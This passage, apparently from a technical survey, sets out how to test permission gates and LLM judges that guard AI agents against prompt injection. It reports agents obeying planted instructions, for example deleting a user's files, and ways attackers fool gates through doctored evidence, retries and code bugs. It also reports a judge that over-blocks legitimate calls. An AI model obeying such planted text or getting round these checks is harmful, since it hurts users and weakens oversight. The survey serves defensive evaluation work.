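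| Informed attacker | Give an attacker the policy and a fixed number of attempts | No forbidden effect at any number of attempts up to the limit | Gaps that fixed attacks miss |
| Legitimate work | Run ordinary tasks with and without the gate | False blocks and lost tasks stay below limits set in advance | Safety that comes from refusing too much |
| Repetition | Rerun the tests after each change of policy, tool or model | Every changed verdict has an intended cause | New gaps in a gate that used to pass |

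### The gate alone

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, originally planned to test a gate for file operations by planting instructions for the agent to read. In a preliminary check, the GPT-5 agent refused more than 95% of them, so a gate that allowed everything would have scored almost perfectly.

Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe proposals directly into the runs. They included reading a private key, deleting another user's files, and making six deletions where the limit was five. Six further proposals were destructive but permitted. The experiment, published in May 2026, compared three set-ups:

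| Set-up | Unsafe proposals blocked | Permitted destructive proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| List of forbidden text patterns | 5 of 18 (27.8%) | 0 of 6 |
| Gate with conditions checked in Lean | 12 of 18 (66.7%) | 0 of 6 |

The Lean-checked gate did much better than the pattern list but fell short of the 95% target that Koomullil had set in advance. Five of its six misses were deletions that the rules allowed because they were within the limit of five. The sixth was a move of a recently changed file, which the rules allowed because they had no age condition for moves. So the gate applied its rules correctly all 18 times, and the misses occurred because the rules differed from the researcher's list of unsafe actions.

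An evaluator can separate these cases by labelling each proposed call twice before the test, once under the written policy and once under the enforced rules. If both forbid a call and the gate allows it, the code is wrong. If only the written policy forbids it, the translation of the policy into rules is incomplete. The five deletions were probably mislabelled, since only the sixth broke the limit.

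The list of proposals should include values on either side of every limit, such as £500.00 and £500.01, and malformed values like the NaN that got past ScopeGate's prototype. It should also include sequences in which each call is harmless until the last.

Submitting calls to the gate can't reveal actions that bypass it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes guardscope, a tool that uses the operating system's own record to determine which of an agent's actions a control checked. For the banking agent, the evaluator would look for payments in the ledger that have no matching verdict from the gate.

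### Faulty evidence

The evaluator first lists every fact the policy reads, such as the saved payees, the fraud record, the customer's approval and the day's total. For each fact, they take a call that the gate allows when the evidence is intact, then damage the evidence for that fact and repeat the call. If the gate had not allowed the original call, a refusal could have some other cause.

Shaw ran a test of this kind on Oathpost, a gate that has to record each decision in a database before answering. The test made 17,810 calls, and Shaw shut down the database, the gate or its cache partway through most of the runs. For agents set to fail closed, the software refused 364 calls, and no call ran without a recorded approval. But by default, Oathpost lets calls run and logs an alert when the gate doesn't answer, so an evaluator should test the settings the operator will use.

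The fail-closed agents in this test made only calls that the policy permits. The results show that a fault can stop a permitted call, but not whether a fault can let a forbidden call through, which is what an attacker would want. The evaluator should repeat each fault with a call that the gate normally refuses.

When a test corrupts the facts a gate relies on, the pass condition should cover only corruption the gate has some means of detecting. A gate should refuse if a fraud record is unreadable, but it can detect that someone has changed "reported" to "not reported" only if it has a signature or a second record to compare. *SSCBench* (2026) sets a similar condition for tests of agents: a claim that an agent relied on a false fact despite contrary evidence is valid only if that evidence was visible before the agent first used the fact. Any fact that someone could falsify without detection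 belongs on the list of things the operator has to trust.

For delayed facts, the evaluator should place the change between the gate's check and the action, because a randomly timed change rarely falls in that gap. Zheng and colleagues pair each harmful change with a harmless one, which also shows how many refusals were unnecessary.

A test may find no failures because it cannot detect them. Shaw checked for this by weakening Oathpost's database so that it confirmed records before saving them safely. The test then found seven lost decisions, with at least one in each of five runs, even though the remaining records still passed their own integrity check. For the payment gate, an evaluator could make the gate treat a missing fraud record as "not reported" and confirm that the test fails.

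### Paired runs

This test directly applies the two-run definition of a conservative gate, using a clean version of the bill in one run and a doctored version in the other. At each step, the evaluator submits the same set of test calls in both runs. The calls go to a copy of the gate so that they don't affect the rest of the run.

Nobody can submit all 5 × 10¹⁸ possible payments, so the choice of test calls matters. For the December bill, the test calls should include a payment to the attacker, a second payment to a saved friend, and a request to save the attacker as a payee. The doctored text should imitate whatever the gate accepts as evidence, because planted account records defeated a payee rule that held against ordinary prose.

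With a deterministic gate, a single change from refusal to approval proves that the gate is not conservative. A change from approval to refusal is safe but may be a false block.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same text, so some changes in verdict are noise. When Yang had three judges reconsider about 100 actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, 10% to 16% of the verdicts changed. The evaluator should therefore also compare clean runs with each other, and measure how much more often refusals become approvals when the text is doctored. The noise is itself a weakness, because an attacker who can retry gets another chance at a favourable verdict.

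### An attacker who knows the policy

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for this test. The attacker knows the policy and can optimise the planted text against the gate, falsify origin labels they can influence, try to persuade the user to approve an action, and look for information leaks. The evaluator measures attack success, remaining utility, the number of approval requests and the added delay. The test should also include attacks that use only permitted actions, since money reached the customer's friend through permitted actions when NOMOS guarded the agent.

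The evaluator should first confirm that each attack can succeed without the gate. The office-work tasks in Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent failed this check because the agent could achieve only three of the tasks' six attacker goals, even when the researchers asked for them directly.

An evaluation should report the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The average success rate per attempt can hide most of the danger. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each of three scenarios. Only 0.3% of the attempts succeed, but the attacker gets through in 30% of the scenarios. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, given earlier, are reported by number of attempts in this way.

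The evaluator also needs to state what information and computing power the attacker had, including whether the attacker could see the gate's code and its reasons for refusing. Zero successes in 100 attempts is weak evidence of robustness if the attacker never received the policy.

### Legitimate work

A gate can harm legitimate work by refusing a permitted call or by indirectly making the agent fail at a task. The evaluator should count false blocks and lost tasks separately, because the two can differ even in a small test. In the banking tests of NOMOS by Yu and colleagues, the agent completed 38 of 48 runs without the gate and 34 with it. The gate refused only three calls in those runs. Two of the refusals blocked a legitimate bill payment, and one stopped a refund that the agent was sending to the wrong account. The rest of the difference came from runs in which the gate refused nothing,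 so it may well be chance.

The cost also depends heavily on the kind of work:

| AgentDojo application | Tasks completed without → with NOMOS | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% → 70.0% | −20.0 to +10.0 |
| Banking | 79.2% → 70.8% | −20.8 to +2.1 |
| Office work | 87.5% → 65.0% | −37.5 to −7.5 |
| Slack | 90.5% → 14.3% | −90.5 to −57.1 |

A single average across these applications would hide that the gate is nearly unusable for Slack. The travel and banking intervals are wide enough to include a loss of a fifth of all tasks, so "no significant loss" is weak evidence that the gate preserves performance there.

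The test tasks should include legitimate actions that look dangerous. *AgentBoundary* (2026) builds tasks in groups of four that vary how risky an action looks and whether it is permitted, while keeping the tools and workflow the same. For the bank, the four could be:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | £120 to the electricity company | £120 to an account named only in a stranger's email |
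| Looks risky | £480 to a new plumber, confirmed by the customer | £480 to a new payee, with no confirmation |

A gate that judges payments only by their size would get two of these wrong, because it would allow the £120 payment to the account from the stranger's email and refuse the £480 payment to the plumber. An LLM judge in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) may be the most extreme case in the literature. It blocked 78% of all the calls an agent proposed, and 91% in banking. A gate that blocks this many calls will have a low attack success rate whether or not it can recognise an attack.

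### What counts as a success

An attack has several stages: the agent may propose the forbidden call, the gate may accept it, the call may run, and harm may follow. A result can change completely depending on which stage the evaluator counts as a successful attack.

Yu and colleagues report that in 122 of the 288 attacked banking runs where NOMOS let no money reach the attacker, the agent proposed the attacker's call and the gate refused it every time. The agent didn't propose that call in the other 166 runs, so they don't test how the gate handles it.

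Later checks can also hide a gate's mistakes. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a gateway accepted unsafe drafts of actions in 40 of 198 attacked or ambiguous trials (20%), but none of the unsafe actions was completed. An evaluator needs both figures, because another deployment may not have the later check.

The gap can be larger for robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for simulated household robots that receive malicious instructions. The RoboGuard defence failed to intervene in 82% of the unsafe episodes, but the harm occurred in only 24%, compared with 48% when the robot had no defence. Failures to intervene often did no damage because the robot couldn't carry out the plan, so a more capable robot might cause harm more often.

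A benchmark's scoring can overcount or undercount successful attacks. When Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, AgentDojo counted 11 of 105 Slack attacks as successful. The gate had refused every harmful call in all 11, but for that attack the benchmark counts the calls an agent attempts, not those that run. In the office-work tests, AgentDojo missed damage in 9 of 560 runs. The gate stopped the agent from sending data to the attacker, so the attack counted as a failure, but the agent had deleted some of the user's emails or files on the attacker's orders. To avoid both errors, the evaluator should compare the contents of the mailbox, ledger or file system before and after each run.

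A decision to escalate is harder to score, because the action has neither run nor been stopped. Yang scored every result twice, once counting escalations as stopped and once as run, and the choice reversed five conclusions. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but eight of these were escalations. If nobody reviews escalations, the gain is 13. If a reviewer rejects 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the expected gain is about 14. An evaluation should report results under both scoring rules and, ideally, measure how often the actual reviewers reject dangerous requests.

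### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a gate wrongly allows a share *p* of forbidden calls. The chance of seeing no false allows in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

| Independent trials with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 45.9% |
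| 16 | 20.6% |
| 18 | 18.5% |
| 122 | 3.0% |
| 288 | 1.3% |
| 368 | 1.0% |

So even if Koomullil's gate had blocked all 18 unsafe proposals, its true failure rate on similar proposals could have been as high as 18.5%. The result for permitted actions, no false blocks in six trials, is compatible with a gate that blocks almost half of them. (A common shortcut, 3/*n*, gives slightly lower limits because it allows a 5% chance instead of 2.5%.)

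These limits assume that the trials are independent, and agent benchmarks rarely satisfy that. The 288 banking runs came from 16 customer tasks, each combined with nine attacker goals and run twice. If the outcome depends mostly on the task, the 18 runs of one task are closer to one trial than to 18. A standard correction estimates the equivalent number of independent trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

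where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ρ = 0 the test is worth 288 trials, and with ρ = 1 it is worth 16, which raises the limit from 1.3% to about 21%. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces it to 107 trials and a limit of 3.4%. When no failures occur, the data give no estimate of ρ, so a careful evaluator reports the limit for 16 tasks as well.

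Grouping the runs by attack gives an even worse figure. Yu and colleagues found that the nine attacker goals reduce to three questions for the gate: who receives the money, who supplied the password, and whether the user asked for the change. If only those three count as independent, the upper limit is 71%. This is probably too pessimistic, but repeating a call that a deterministic gate has already refused adds no information unless the evidence has changed. An evaluation of such a gate should therefore focus more on varying the calls than on repeating them.

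Shaw makes the same point about faults. Failures are likely only in the fraction of a second around a fault, so Shaw counts faults instead of decisions. Most types of fault occurred just five times, and by the formula, five faults without a failure leave an upper limit of 52% on the failure rate per fault. The tests returned 125,112 decisions, all of them recorded. The shortcut would put the failure rate per decision below 0.0024%, but Shaw does not claim that bound.

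### Why an average can't bound a searching attacker

More trials narrow the interval around an average, but an attacker doesn't have to choose calls the way the evaluator did. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the gate wrongly allows call *x* and 0 if it doesn't. A test on calls drawn from some distribution *D* estimates

E[*f*(*x*)] for *x* drawn from *D*,

whereas an attacker who can search freely gets

max *f*(*x*) over every call *x* they can cause.

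For a deterministic gate, the maximum is either 0 or 1, however small the average. Suppose a programming error makes the payment gate skip the payee check when the amount is exactly £256.00. That is one of 50,000 possible amounts up to £500, so a test with 288 random amounts has a 99.4% chance of missing it. An attacker who has read the code writes £256.00 in the bill and succeeds the first time.

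Even if an attacker doesn't search for weaknesses, a low upper limit on the failure rate isn't very reassuring when they can easily make many attempts. A gate with no failures in 288 independent trials could still have a failure rate of 1.3%, which would give an attacker a 72% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Unlike tests, a proof that covers every call can bound the maximum, within its assumptions. Tests can target cases where errors are likely, which is why the plan includes boundary values, faults in each piece of evidence and an attacker who reads the policy. The sample averages are still useful for comparing two versions of a gate on the same cases or estimating how often ordinary accidents will get through.

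### After every change

These results apply only to the tested combination of policy, tools and models, so the evaluator should keep the submitted calls, with their evidence and verdicts, and replay them after each change. If a call that the old version refused is now approved, and the intended policy change doesn't explain why, the new version should not go live.

When developers add or update a tool, evaluators need to write new test calls, because the stored ones can't cover any new arguments. The change may also open a route around the gate, so evaluators have to repeat the search for unchecked actions.

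Changing the agent's model doesn't change a deterministic gate's verdict on a stored call, but it can change which calls the agent makes. With the same NOMOS rules, the agent made the office-work deletions the attacker ordered when it ran on Llama-3.3-70B, but Yu and colleagues report none with their main model. Tests that involve an agent therefore need repeating when the model changes, even if the gate stays the same.

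A gate that uses an LLM judge changes when the judge's model changes, and the operator may not notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older version, Opus 4.8, handled 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the model name in a response field. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing the collections would partly have meant comparing two models.

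The version of the judge model can greatly affect the results. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, counting escalations as catches. Test conditions matter too. An earlier set of results, recorded as using the same Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions, while the later set had 21 misses and 76 false alarms. An evaluation should therefore log the model named in every response and submit actions to the judge in the same way as the deployed system does.

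### What the benchmarks leave out

Running this plan on existing recordings is difficult because they lack much of the evidence that gates need. Kekatos and colleagues audited AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 6,899 | 483 | 571 |
| With an explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| With an identifiable recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
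| With an identifiable object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| With real timestamps | none | none | none |
| With the state before and after a call | none | none | none |

AgentDojo has no approvals because each run contains only one user message, at the start, and the agent never returns with a proposal for the user to approve. STAC has more conversation, and a search of the users' messages found wording that grants permission in 39 of its 483 attacks. Only three of those attacks had the wording before the harmful step, where a gate could have used it.

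Approvals can be easy to record. Kekatos and colleagues found permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recordings (52.5%) from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. τ-bench's policies tell the agent to ask first, and its users send about seven messages per conversation. But it has no attacks, so it can't test whether a gate resists them. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's style of conversation with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

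The missing timestamps make it impossible to test any policy with a time limit. For example, if consent to export data lasts 24 hours, the policy permits an export after 12 hours but not after 48. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test such a rule.

They propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. For a payment of the December bill, these could be:

| Fields | Example | What an evaluator can check |
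|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 3 December, 09:14 | Whether an approval had expired |
| `actor`, `session_id` | The banking agent, in today's session | Whether the approval belongs to this agent and session |
| `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | The payment tool, a transfer, the December bill, the electricity company | Whether the rule covers this call |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | The bill file, untrusted | Where the account number came from |
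| `approval_id` | The customer's confirmation | Whether someone approved this exact payment |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The balance before and after | What the call really did |

The software that runs a benchmark has this information when it makes a tool call, so recording it should be easy. But the fields can't make up for a conversation in which the user never gets to answer, and they describe only what the agent did. Comparing gates or repeating a test after a change would also require recording the gate's verdict, the rule behind it, and the versions of the policy and of every model involved.
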